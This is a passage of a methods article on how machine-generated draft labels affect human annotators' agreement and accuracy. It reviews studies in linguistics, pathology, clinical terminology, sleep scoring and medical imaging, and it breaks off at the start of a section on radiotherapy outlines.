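Cohen's kappa does not correct for the agreement that a shared draft adds. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) that kappa's correction for chance uses only each annotator's label frequencies and treats the two annotators as independent. A shared draft can leave those frequencies much as they were, and the extra agreement then raises kappa as if the annotators had reached it independently. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.5, so a rise in agreement from 70% to 77.5% increases kappa from 0.40 to 0.55. Artstein and Poesio also caution that "achieving good agreement cannot ensure validity", because two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

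### The independence assumption

The formula assumes that each annotator adopts draft labels independently of the other and is equally likely to do so on every item. Real annotators probably accept the same plausible labels and question the same odd ones. If they adopted the draft on the same half of the items, agreement in the example would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 85%. If each adopted it only where the other did not, agreement would stay at 70%.

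The effect also depends on which labels annotators adopt from the draft. Agreement does not change if they adopt only labels they would have chosen anyway. It rises more than the formula predicts if they rely on the draft mainly when they are unsure, because they would otherwise have disagreed on those items. The 77.5% figure therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the level of agreement in a real project.

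### When higher agreement is a real improvement

An annotator who keeps a draft label may have realised on reflection that their own first idea was a mistake. Drafts can prevent a lot of disagreement this way, because much of it comes from slips. Berzak and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Sampson and Babarczy in which annotation errors were the main source of disagreement between experts on English syntax.

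Their own experiment shows that removing errors raises agreement even without a shared draft. For each of 300 sentences from the Penn Treebank, two people labelled the grammar from scratch, and two others each reviewed one of the results. After review, agreement on part-of-speech tags rose from 94.78% to 95.65%. Agreement on syntax, where both the link between words and its label had to match, rose from 88.32% to 90.33%. The two versions of each sentence stayed separate throughout, so copying from a common source cannot explain the rise.

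Oversights have a similar effect. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* marked attributes of speakers, such as being vegetarian, in more than 10,000 texts. An expert later reviewed the cases where the annotators and a language model disagreed. Nearly all the annotators' marks in these cases were correct, but for many attributes they had found only about half of the examples. Two people who each miss a different half will often disagree. A draft that marked the missing examples could raise both their agreement and their accuracy.

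### Comparing correctors with people who never saw the draft

One way to separate real improvement from copying is to compare an annotator who corrects the draft with one who works from scratch. In the model above, their expected agreement is *aq* + (1 − *a*)*p*. If *p* and *q* are equal, this is *p*, however often the first annotator adopts the draft. If people match the draft less often than they match each other (*q* < *p*), careless adoption lowers their expected agreement.

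Schulz and colleagues could make this comparison because some of their experts never received suggestions. The experts marked steps of reasoning, such as proposing a hypothesis or evaluating evidence, in texts by students of medicine and teaching. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that can handle passages of any length and is read on the same scale as kappa. For the teaching texts, with two experts in each group, the results were:

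| | Earlier texts, no suggestions | First texts with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Within the group given suggestions | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Within the control group | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Between the two groups | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Much of the rise in agreement also appeared in the control group, so practice or easier texts probably explain that part. The group with suggestions was ahead by 0.04 in this phase, and by 0.10 and 0.07 in the next two. The suggestions made little difference to agreement on the medical texts.

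In both subjects, the suggestions shifted experts' labels toward the model's, raising their agreement with it to about 0.1 above the control group's. But agreement between the groups stayed close to agreement within the control group, which is good evidence against careless copying. Members of the control group agreed with the model far less (0.42 in the first phase on the teaching texts) than with each other, so if the other experts had adopted many suggestions without thinking, agreement between the groups should have fallen well below 0.73. This comparison supports Schulz and colleagues, who call the bias negligible, although it rests on very few people.

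In a later phase, each expert received suggestions from a model trained on that person's own earlier labels. Agreement on the teaching texts fell from 0.80 to 0.72. Suggestions that differ between experts should lower agreement, and Schulz and colleagues attribute the drop to this. However, the control group's agreement also fell, from 0.73 to 0.67, so harder texts could account for most of the drop.

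### Higher agreement with unchanged accuracy in Czech

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, measured agreement and accuracy in the same experiment. They were preparing to label the syntax of two million words of Czech and wanted to know whether starting from a parser's draft would harm the result. For every word, the annotator picks its head, which is the word it depends on, and one of 25 relations between the two. In "The cake will be auctioned", for example, "cake" depends on "auctioned" as its subject. The unlabelled attachment score is the percentage of words with the right head. The labelled attachment score also requires the right relation.

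The researchers prepared eight texts of 1,250 words each, matched for features such as sentence length. Two annotators corrected the parser's draft of a text while two others labelled it from scratch, and the pairs swapped roles for the next text. Nobody labelled the same text twice. On some texts the annotators also had other aids, namely automatic checks for breaches of the guidelines, an existing analysis of the sentence's meaning, or both. The results without these aids and with both of them were:

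| | Draft, no other aids | From scratch, no other aids | Draft, both aids | From scratch, both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled attachment score | 96.5 | 96.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Labelled attachment score | 95.0 | 94.5 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| Kappa for heads | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Kappa for relations | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

(The kappa for relations covers only words to which both annotators gave the same head.)

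When annotators had no other aids, the draft barely changed their accuracy but cut their disagreement over relations from roughly 4% of these words to 1%. Mikulová and colleagues conclude that the annotators were more consistent because the draft influenced their judgement. If they had measured only agreement, the draft would have seemed to improve the labels.

Among annotators working from scratch, agreement and accuracy were both higher with the two aids than without them, and the labelled score rose by 2.3 points. With the aids, these annotators agreed just as often as those correcting a draft, and slightly more on a more detailed kappa that also counts markers for features such as ellipsis (0.99 against 0.98).

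The finding that the draft did no harm is less precise than the scores suggest. The two labelled scores without other aids each have a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, so by the usual calculation the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about two. The reference labels also depended partly on the draft, because the people who set the guidelines made the labels by comparing all four annotations of each text and settling the differences. A parser error counted as correct if both correctors left it in place and both of the other annotators happened to make the same mistake. Half of the annotations came from people who never saw the draft, so this reference probably hid fewer errors than one made only from corrected drafts would have.

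The draft also saved time. Mikulová and colleagues report that labelling from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long, but the ratio of total minutes is less than 1.5. The higher figure may be an average of the annotators' individual ratios, which varied widely. One annotator spent 260 minutes on four texts with drafts and 630 on four without, while another spent 740 and 845.

### Two pathologists with and without a draft

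In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested for anchoring by removing the draft. In their system, a language model reads pathology reports and fills in the fields of a cancer registry, such as tumour grade. Two pathologists corrected the model's entries for 893 reports, and a third settled their disagreements. Across 41 fields with fixed categories, the first two reached a weighted mean kappa of 0.844.

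In the published *Review Reports*, a peer reviewer objected that the model being evaluated had also produced the initial labels, and asked for independently labelled samples or a measure of agreement such as kappa. Kappa alone would not have resolved the objection, because it can rise when annotators share a bias towards the draft labels.

Chow and colleagues also had both pathologists relabel 196 of the reports without drafts. They calculated the change in kappa for 93 combinations of pathologist, organ and field. The median change was zero and the mean was 0.015. Kappa rose in 14 combinations, fell in 7 and stayed the same in 72. The researchers conclude that the drafts did not systematically anchor the pathologists, and that the kappa of 0.844 would have been similar without the drafts.

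The result makes a large effect on agreement unlikely, but stable agreement does not show that the labels stayed the same. Suppose both pathologists record grade 3 for ten tumours when the draft proposes it, and both record grade 2 for the same tumours without the draft. They agree on all ten both times, although every label has changed. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a real case in which two annotators scored 250 texts for a second time, and their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than with their own earlier scores.

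The breakdown by pathologist suggests that Chow and colleagues compared each person's labels with the final reference labels as well as with the other pathologist's. That would be a better test, because the reference labels came from the pass with drafts, so anchored labels should have matched them more closely than unaided ones did. But the pathologists had already seen the 196 reports, and the main article does not give the time between the two passes. If they remembered their earlier answers, any influence of the draft could have carried over. Schulz and colleagues showed that this can happen with medical texts. After the suggestions stopped, experts who had received them still agreed with the model more than the control group did.

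The samples were also small. The 196 reports covered ten organs, which leaves about 20 for each, and kappa on an easy field may already be so high that it has no room to change. It would be more informative to count how many labels each pathologist changed between the passes and how many of those changes moved away from the draft. Memory would not affect the labels made without drafts if they came from pathologists who had never seen the reports. Even then, the study would need reference labels made without the drafts to show whether the drafts had improved accuracy.

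### What a dataset paper should report

When annotators correct the same draft, their kappa alone is weak evidence of label quality. Readers also need to know how well annotators agree when they label from scratch, which a project can measure on a random subset. *CORWA* (2022), a dataset of related-work sections from scientific papers, comes close to this. One annotator corrected a model's labels for each section, and the other relabelled 50 sections from scratch. Kappa ranged from 0.824 to 0.965 across three tasks. Because only one annotator started from the draft, a shared draft did not inflate these figures.

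The subset must be large enough to measure agreement precisely. If two people agree on 70% of 200 items, the margin of error is about 6 points, nearly as large as the rise in the example with *a* at 0.5. With 1,000 items, it is about 3 points.

The paper should also report agreement between annotators who used the draft, and state what that agreement was measured on. In *Building an annotated corpus for automatic metadata extraction* (2023), pairs of annotators checked the same machine-labelled journal references, and the researchers calculated kappa on whether each annotator judged the data correct or incorrect. Kappa on these judgements can be a much stricter test than kappa on the finished labels. Suppose two annotators check 100 draft labels and each corrects five, but they have only two corrections in common. They agree on 94 finished labels, and with ten equally common categories kappa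 is about 0.93. Kappa on the decision to correct is only 0.37, because two people who each change 5% of the labels at random would agree on 90.5% of those decisions.

Readers also need to know how closely the labels match the draft, both when annotators correct it and when they work from scratch. In the simple model, an annotator with the draft matches it at a rate *m* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*, so

*a* = (*m* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

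If people match the draft on 70% of items from scratch and on 85% when correcting it, *a* is 0.5. This estimates how strongly the draft influences the labels, but not whether that influence is harmful. *PGxCorpus, a manually annotated corpus for pharmacogenomics* (2020) reports that 94.1% of the draft's annotations matched something in the final version, counting partial overlaps and ignoring the type of label. But the draft contained only 64% of the final annotations, so the annotators did more than approve it.

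To find out whether the draft helped or harmed, the project has to measure accuracy against reference labels made by people who never saw it. It should use the same reference for labels made with and without the draft, preferably on the same items. *eyeNotate* (2025), a study of a tool for labelling eye-tracking recordings, reports both accuracy and agreement separately for each condition, so readers can check whether a change in agreement came with a change in accuracy. Its three trained annotators were right 94.76% of the time without machine support and 94.55% with it.

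## Whether experts catch the machine's wrong and missing labels

A draft can leave overall accuracy unchanged while preventing mistakes on some items and causing them on others. To separate these effects, researchers put mistakes into a draft on purpose and count how many the annotators correct. In the most detailed study of this kind, pathology experts corrected about three quarters of the planted errors in one task but about a quarter of the false labels in another.

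### The error that remains after correction

Subtracting the final accuracy from 1 gives the share of labels still wrong after correction. With *e* for the draft's error rate, and *u* and *o* again for the undercorrection and overcorrection rates, this share is

*E* = *e* · *u* + (1 − *e*) · *o*

Suppose annotators working from scratch get 6% of labels wrong. When they correct a draft, they accept 30% of its wrong labels and change 2% of its right ones to wrong ones. If 10% of the draft's labels are wrong, the accepted errors make up 3% of all labels and the new errors 1.8%, so the final error rate is 4.8% and the draft has helped. If 20% are wrong, the final error rate is 6% plus 1.6%, or 7.6%, and the annotators would have done better without the draft. (Fort and Sagot's experienced annotator did better without a draft than with the poorer of two drafts.) At these rates, the draft makes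 no difference to the final error rate when (6 − 2) / (30 − 2), or about 14%, of its labels are wrong.

The draft may not have caused all of the accepted errors. Suppose that annotators working from scratch would mislabel 15% of the items the draft gets wrong (a tenth of the total) and 5% of the rest, which again makes 6% overall. The draft then raises their error rate by 15 points on the first group and lowers it by 3 points on the second. Across all items, this adds 1.5 points and removes 2.7, so the error rate falls from 6% to 4.8%.

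Counting how often people change a machine's drafts is no substitute for planting errors, because very different error rates can produce the same rate of changes. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* examined 159,630 heart recordings that a program had interpreted, and found that physicians modified about 30% of the interpretations. The rate of changes is *e*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *e*)*o*, where *e* is the share of interpretations that are wrong, *u* is the share of wrong ones that physicians accept, and *o* is the share of right ones that they spoil. If 32% of the interpretations were wrong, and physicians accepted a tenth of those and spoiled 2% of the right ones, they would change about 30% and leave fewer than 5% of all interpretations wrong. If half were wrong, and physicians accepted 42% of those and again spoiled 2% of the right ones, they would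 also change 30%, but 22% of all interpretations would still be wrong.

Items with a known answer resolve the ambiguity if there are enough of them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used test images to check an annotator who was looking for wrong labels in image collections. The annotator accepted four of the 14 wrong labels (29%) and rejected none of the right ones. At those rates, if an annotator rejects 10% of a collection's labels, about 14% are probably wrong (10 / 0.71). But with only 14 wrong labels in the test, the true acceptance rate for wrong labels could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%.

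### Ten pathology experts and three tasks

For *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, Marzahl and colleagues asked ten pathology experts to label 20 images for each of three tasks, first from scratch and then, after a two-week break, by correcting draft labels. This produced 26,015 annotations on 1,200 labelled images. The researchers made these draft labels by planting errors in the reference labels, but told the experts that a computer had generated the drafts.

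The easiest task, taken from the diagnosis of asthma in horses, was to sort cells from lung fluid into five types that look clearly different. In the draft annotations, the researchers changed the type of 15 cells on five images and left out one cell on each of five other images.

In the second task, the experts graded the iron content of cells to assess bleeding in the lungs. Iron content varies continuously, so the border between two grades is a matter of judgement. The researchers removed cell labels from five images, raised every grade by one on five others, and added to another five ten marks of the kind a faulty detector produces, such as duplicates.

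The remaining task was to find dividing cells in skin tumours from dogs. These cells are rare, and pathologists often disagree about them. The researchers removed the labels for 149 of these cells from the draft, a fifth of the total, and added the same number of false labels. They used a neural network's scores to sort the planted errors by difficulty.

The table gives the mean time per image and the mean concordance, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the labels matched the reference:

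| | Seconds, from scratch | Seconds, with the draft | Concordance, from scratch | Concordance, with the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma cells | 106 | 15 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Iron grades | 51 | 45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Dividing cells | 338 | 111 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Concordance rose significantly in every task. Time fell significantly for asthma cells and dividing cells but not for iron grades, which experts cannot check at a glance. The article gives a minimum time of 222 seconds for dividing cells with the draft, which is twice the mean, so at least one printed time is wrong and the threefold saving is uncertain. The article also describes the gain on asthma cells as fivefold, but the means it reports give a sevenfold gain.

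The results for the planted errors are less favourable. The next table shows how often the experts corrected each kind of error, and how often they had handled the same cells correctly when working from scratch. A false dividing cell counts as handled correctly if the expert removed it from the draft or, from scratch, never marked it.

| Planted error | Corrected in the draft | Right from scratch |
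|---|---|---|
| Asthma: wrong cell type | 78% | 86% |
| Asthma: missing cell | 78% | 84% |
| Asthma: detector fault | 67% | 75% |
| Iron: wrong grade | 57% | 59% |
| Iron: missing cell | 10% | 28% |
| Iron: detector fault | 54% | 60% |
| Dividing: missing, easy to spot | 41% | 66% |
| Dividing: missing, medium | 26% | 43% |
| Dividing: missing, hard to spot | 18% | 26% |
| Dividing: false, easy to recognise | 29% | 86% |
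| Dividing: false, medium | 23% | 83% |
| Dividing: false, hard to recognise | 16% | 74% |

The experts did worse with the draft in every row, and by far the largest gap is for cells the draft wrongly labelled as dividing. They left 71% to 84% of these labels in place, depending on difficulty, but had marked only 14% to 26% of the same cells as dividing when they worked from scratch. This is automation bias as defined earlier, because the experts had already judged these images more accurately without the draft.

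The experts left 43% of the inflated iron grades uncorrected, but they also got 41% of the same cells wrong when they graded them unaided. Nearly all of the undercorrection therefore reflects the difficulty of the grading.

Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Ten experts had five missing asthma cells to restore, so the difference between 84% and 78% is three out of 50 opportunities. The article reports no significance tests for individual kinds of planted error. The gap of nearly 60 points for false dividing cells is less likely to be chance, because it comes from 149 cells and ten people and is about the same at all three levels of difficulty.

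The order of the two rounds does not explain the poor catch rates either. Everyone worked from scratch first, so practice and any memory of the images should have made errors in the draft easier to find. Practice probably also inflated the time savings.

### How much of the score came from the draft

Higher concordance is compatible with the low catch rates because the drafts consisted mostly of reference labels. An expert who accepted every label unchecked would have scored well. Marzahl and colleagues plot the score of an unchanged draft beside the experts' scores but do not give its value in the text.

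For dividing cells, one can estimate how much the experts' corrections added to the draft's score. The estimate assumes that the score is the number of correctly marked cells divided by all the cells in the reference labels, the expert's labels or both. The draft contains 80% of the true cells, plus false ones equal to another 20%, so it would score 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67, if left untouched. The experts averaged 0.70. On this estimate, their corrections added about 0.03, and nearly all of the rise from 0.43 came with the draft.

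The annotators restored about 28% of the missing cells and removed about 23% of the false ones. With only those corrections, the score would have been roughly 0.74. The actual score was lower, so they probably also deleted some true cells or marked new false ones.

The improvement also did not carry over to tumour grading, where pathologists use these counts to check whether a region contains at least seven dividing cells. By that threshold, the experts overestimated the count in 6 cases and underestimated it in 15 when they worked from scratch. With the draft, they overestimated it in 9 and underestimated it in 13, so the total number of errors rose from 21 to 22.

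Marzahl and colleagues also tested whether the surviving errors harmed a machine-learning model. They trained a small neural network to recognise dividing cells, first on each expert's labels separately and then on the combined labels of two to ten experts. They also tried a training method of their own, which gives more weight to cells that more experts had marked. The mean accuracies were:

| Labels used for training | From scratch | With the draft |
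|---|---|---|
| One expert | 84% | 90% |
| Several experts, standard method | 87% | 91% |
| Several experts, weighted by votes | 88% | 91% |

A network trained on machine labels that one expert had corrected could do better than one trained on labels that up to nine experts had made from scratch. Accuracy also depended less on which expert did the work, ranging from 89% to 90% with corrected labels and from 74% to 87% with from-scratch labels.

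This result may be biased in favour of the draft, because the cells used to test the network came from the same published dataset that supplied the reference labels for the drafts. If that dataset's makers had a peculiar way of recognising dividing cells, it would appear in both the corrected labels and the test.

Marzahl and colleagues give the other reason themselves. They added exactly as many false cells as they removed true ones, which may have kept the errors from biasing the network in either direction. A real detector's errors are not balanced in this way. If it mostly misses cells, and experts restore only a quarter of them, the finished dataset will contain too few cells.

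### Annotators who corrected most of a program's mistakes

By contrast, annotators in the FrameNet experiment by Rehbein and colleagues corrected most of the program's mistakes. The program's draft had an F1 score of only about 67 out of 100 for the choice of frame, yet the six annotators who corrected it averaged 89, compared with 87 when they worked from scratch. Even if every remaining error was a wrong frame they had accepted from the draft, they must have corrected about two thirds of its mistakes.

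Rehbein and colleagues also found that annotators struggled with the same frames whether or not they had a draft, and that the program struggled with different ones. If annotators had simply been accepting the program's output, their errors should have resembled the program's. The researchers concluded that noisy drafts do not corrupt annotators "on a grand scale". In a later journal article, *Is it worth the effort?*, they reported that drafts improved quality overall.

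These results are only partly reassuring. Three of the six annotators were the researchers themselves, who knew what the study was about and had every reason to stay alert. The study compared errors using average scores for each frame and did not track whether individual wrong labels were corrected. The improved draft already scored 91 on its own, and annotators who started from it averaged 92. All six did better with this draft than from scratch, but most of the quality was already in the draft, as in the pathology study.

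The draft's quality may explain why people were so alert. In an earlier pilot, annotators often ignored the program's error-prone suggestions. Errors remind annotators to check the draft, and they see far more of them when it is wrong a third of the time than when it is nearly always right.

Expertise and familiarity with the work may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested domain experts on tasks that suited their work. Of the nine that found bias, those that also met these conditions had much weaker evidence of it than the rest. The survey suggests that participants in many of the others had no incentive to review the machine's advice properly. The dividing-cell results are a strong exception, since finding such cells is a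 routine part of grading tumours.

### Clinicians who marked fewer terms of their own

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied a task in which annotators both search and judge. Eighteen clinicians, including 14 third- or fourth-year medical students, marked every medical term in patient notes and matched each to one of more than 400,000 concepts. For example, they had to recognise that "carbo" in a note about breast cancer meant the drug carboplatin.

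The clinicians first highlighted terms themselves, and some then received a list of ten suggested concepts for each term. These clinicians had learned where the program was weak. When a term was difficult and the list lacked the right concept, they searched further 82% to 85% of the time, and they finished with about as many right answers as clinicians who had no suggestions.

The researchers then removed the right concept from some lists that would normally have included it. For these terms, clinicians searched further only 73% of the time, and they marked and matched an average of 53% correctly, compared with 76% in the other groups. People who have learned where a machine usually fails are less prepared for its mistakes elsewhere. Studies that plant errors may therefore underestimate or overestimate how often annotators leave real errors uncorrected, depending on whether the planted errors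 fall where annotators expect them.

In the second stage, most of the clinicians started from notes with terms already marked and matched to concepts. The draft covered 76% of the terms, and 85% of its concepts were right. One group's draft also had false marks on phrases that should have been left unmarked. The clinicians accepted over 99% of the fully correct suggestions. The median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong concepts. Those who received false marks kept 33% of them on average, including one on the word "sister".

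These rates are low compared with those in the pathology study. The errors that remained often looked plausible at a glance. For example, ten clinicians accepted the concept "persistence" for a patient with a persistent cough, although the vocabulary defines it as mental perseverance. The screen showed each concept's category and had a button for its definition, so they could have found the mistake with one click.

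The terms that the draft had left unmarked were a larger problem. The median clinician with a draft marked 58% of these, compared with 74% for clinicians without one. Only three clinicians worked without a draft, but comparing each clinician's performance with their own first-stage work on similar terms supports the result. Performance fell by an average of 12% among those who had a draft and rose by an average of 4% among those who did not. It fell most for compound terms such as "decompensated CHF" (a form of heart failure).

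In a rough calculation for 100 terms, the draft marked 76 and matched about 11 of those to the wrong concept. At the median rate, clinicians left two of these 11 errors uncorrected. Of the 24 unmarked terms, clinicians with a draft missed about ten, and clinicians without one missed about six. With a draft, unmarked terms therefore accounted for about five times as many final errors as wrong concepts did, although they were only about twice as common in the draft.

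The draft still did more good than harm overall. About 65 of the 100 terms had a fully correct suggestion. Clinicians working from scratch got 14% of these wrong or missed them, which is about nine terms, while those with the draft got wrong or missed less than one. The draft therefore saved about eight terms, roughly twice the four or so lost to extra omissions, and Levy and colleagues found slightly higher overall performance with it. But human annotators are usually most needed for the terms that a program misses.

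None of the clinicians noticed the change in their own behaviour. All of them said that the draft had made the remaining terms easier to mark. One reported having "made sure to double check" for unmarked parts, but the share of terms missing from the draft that this clinician marked had dropped from 63% to 37%. A project therefore cannot rely on its annotators' own accounts to find out about omissions.

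### Why missing labels are hard to notice

An annotator can see a wrong label and only has to compare it with the item it belongs to. Nothing shows where a label is missing, so the annotator has to search the whole image or text as thoroughly as if the machine had labeled nothing. When the machine's labels are good, that search seems unnecessary.

Marks also affect where people look. In experiments on finding cancers in breast X-rays, a computer highlighted suspicious areas before people began to search. People missed some cancers as a result, and *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that this is because they give priority to the highlighted areas and search the rest less. In one of its experiments, a wrongly placed mark also made people more likely to find a cancer and then dismiss it as benign.

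*The message matters* describes how people miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer, whether they are volunteers in a laboratory or specialists reading breast X-rays. If a detector improves from missing one cell in five to missing one in fifty, annotators will search many images without finding a missing cell, and they may restore a smaller share of the cells that are missing.

Delaying the computer's marks is one way to test the attention explanation. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared people who saw the marks from the start with people who searched before seeing them. The second group missed fewer cancers without raising more false alarms. *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection* used a similar order for labelling dividing cells. A pathologist screened all the images twice from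 scratch before a model proposed cells that the pathologist might have overlooked.

Missing labels are harder to correct than wrong ones in some tasks but not in others. In the pathology study, experts caught missing asthma cells exactly as often as wrong cell types, and they restored missing dividing cells slightly more often than they removed false ones. With iron grades, they corrected 57% of the wrong grades but restored only 10% of the missing cells. The crowd participants in the earlier study of the same task had done better with missing cells. The difference may depend on how crowded the images are, how much a cell stands out, and how easily an annotator can settle a doubtful case.

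The best setting for a program that must trade missed objects against false marks depends on which kind of error the project's own annotators catch more often. Levy and colleagues recommend a cautious program that marks only objects it detects with high confidence, because their clinicians hesitated to remove even obviously false marks. Ganchev and colleagues (2007), whose work Rehbein and colleagues summarise, took the opposite approach and used a program that marked almost anything that might be a gene name. Annotators only had to reject false marks instead of searching for names, and the work went noticeably faster. The same approach would have failed with dividing cells, where experts left most of the false marks in place.

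### Suggestions in sleep scoring and breast imaging

Sleep scoring is a good test of undercorrection because the annotator never has to search. A technologist looks at recordings of brain activity, eye movement and muscle tone, and assigns a sleep stage to every 30-second segment. In *World of ScoreCraft*, Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues (2025) had 16 technologists score the same hour of sleep, recorded both with standard laboratory equipment and with a device that patients apply themselves. In some sessions, half of the segments came with a suggested stage. A single human scorer had supplied all the suggestions, but half carried a robot symbol and half a human one. The researchers changed some of the suggestions to stages that technologists commonly confuse with the right one.

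| | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equipment | 85.4% | 82.1% | 90.8% |
| Self-applied device | 81.5% | 74.2% | 88.0% |

The technologists followed few of the wrong suggestions. They were still right 82.1% of the time on the standard recordings, so undercorrection was at most about 18%. On the newer, self-applied device, it was at most about 26%. Most had no experience with that device, which may be why they deferred more. Whether a suggestion appeared to come from an AI or a person did not significantly affect accuracy.

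Even this modest drop may overstate the influence of the wrong suggestions. Holm and colleagues intended 20% of the suggestions to be wrong, but the original scorer often disagreed with the technologists' majority vote. Measured against that vote, 32% were wrong on the standard recordings and 42% on the self-applied device. Segments on which scorers disagree are probably harder than average, so accuracy on them would have been lower even without suggestions, whereas the figures in the first column also cover the easy segments. Marzahl and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same cells.

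The unplanned errors also show how easily *e* can depart from its intended value in a planted-error study. With the rates in the table, the formula gives a final error of about 12% for segments with suggestions on the standard recordings, against 14.6% without them. On the self-applied device it gives about 18% against 18.5%, so the higher error rate removes nearly all of the benefit. Whole sessions on this device were less accurate with suggestions than without (78.3% against 81.5%), a drop that the figures for right and wrong suggestions cannot explain.

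*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far less. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned standard categories to 50 breast X-rays after seeing a category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

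The effect may have been larger because the system made no mistakes at first, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust it. The study also compares right suggestions only with wrong ones, and gives no figure for unaided work on the same images. The comparison shows that suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists, but some of the cases with wrong suggestions might have been difficult anyway.

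### Real errors in tumour estimates

Planted errors can be unrealistic, so *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a working model that made its own mistakes. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. At least two weeks later, they estimated again, this time seeing the model's prediction. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the others, some of which came from collections it had not been trained on.

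With the model's help, the experts' estimates were closer to the reference values on average, but they were no more often on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (7%), an expert whose unaided estimate had been on the correct side followed a wrong prediction to the wrong side. In 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one.

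This 7% is not comparable with the 71% to 84% for false dividing cells, so the difference is not evidence that experts have become more careful. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all judgements, including those in which the prediction was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. An undercorrection rate would be higher because it divides only by the cases in which the machine was wrong.

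Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without the model. Estimating a percentage by eye is imprecise, and an expert who says 27% could easily say 23% two weeks later. A second round without the model would have shown how often this happens. The evidence for anchoring is stronger because it uses the full range of estimates. On average, the model's prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier judgement did.

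### When the reference labels are in doubt

These catch rates all depend on someone's judgment of which labels are wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) show how much can change when a different group of experts makes that judgment. Their annotators were 51 secondary-school students without medical training, so the results are weak evidence of how experts behave, but the scoring problem applies to any annotator.

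The students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a program trained on labels from the same public collection. The researchers chose the images so that the program's answers differed from the collection's labels on 15 of them. Judged by those labels, the program's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. Seeing its output led students to correct 184 wrong answers and change 59 right ones to wrong ones.

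A radiologist and two radiology trainees then graded the images without seeing the existing labels. They graded 23 of the 50 as borderline, neither clearly healthy nor clearly arthritic. On the other 27, accuracy was 78.4% without the program and 80.8% with it, a difference that was not significant in the main analysis. Students had changed 61 answers from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong.

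Baltay and colleagues report that the undercorrection rate, the share of all cases in which students followed a wrong prediction, also changed, from 15.6% with the original labels to 7.8% with the new ones. The program was wrong in 30% of cases by the original labels and about 22% by the new ones, so the students accepted 52% or 35% of its errors, respectively. About half of the fall in the undercorrection rate came from leaving out the borderline images, and the rest from relabelling.

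Neither set of labels is clearly better. The three new graders often disagreed before they discussed the images, with a kappa of only 0.18 across the five grades, and they gave higher grades on average than the original labels. Under the original labels, most of the program's apparent benefit came from borderline images, where the program steered students towards the collection's way of settling doubtful cases.

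The same doubt applies to some of the errors in the pathology study. Experts working from scratch marked 26% of the hardest false cells as dividing, so a few of those cells may really have been dividing, in which case experts were right to leave them in the draft. This is much less likely for the easiest false cells, because experts marked only 14% of them as dividing when working from scratch but left 71% of them in the draft.

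## Correcting outlines in medical images

Draft and corrected outlines are both usually partly right. If part of a boundary is 10 mm off and the annotator moves it 3 mm in the right direction, the outline has improved, but that part is still 7 mm off. Researchers therefore measure how close the corrected outline is to a reference outline, using the Dice coefficient or the distance between the boundaries in millimetres.

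The same distance between two outlines can give different Dice values, depending on their size. If the reference is a circle with a radius of 30 mm and the annotator draws one with a radius of 33 mm, Dice is about 0.9. With radii of 60 and 63 mm, it is about 0.95, although the outlines are 3 mm apart in both cases.

Often there is also no single right boundary. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas-based segmentation tool for male pelvis CT images*, Casati, Piffer and colleagues (2022) explain that muscle and bone mark only part of the edge of the pelvic lymph-node region. Doctors draw the rest at an arbitrary 7 mm from the blood vessels, which are hard to see on a scan without contrast dye.

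A simple model shows when a draft helps. Suppose the draft's boundary is *d* millimetres from the reference and the annotator leaves a share *k* of that error in place. The final error is *k* · *d*. If the same annotator would be *m* millimetres out when working from scratch, the draft produces a better outline only when

*d* < *m* / *k*

With *m* at 3 mm and *k* at 0.7, the draft has to be within about 4.3 mm of the reference to help. An annotator who leaves only 40% of the error can benefit from drafts up to 7.5 mm from the reference.

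### Thirteen physicians and competing drafts

The fullest evidence comes from radiotherapy. Before treatment, doctors outline the target, the tissue that the radiation should reach, and the nearby organs that it should spare. In online adaptive radiotherapy, they update these outlines while the patient lies on the treatment table. Software transfers the earlier outlines to a new scan of that day's anatomy, and a physician corrects them before the software recalculates the dose.

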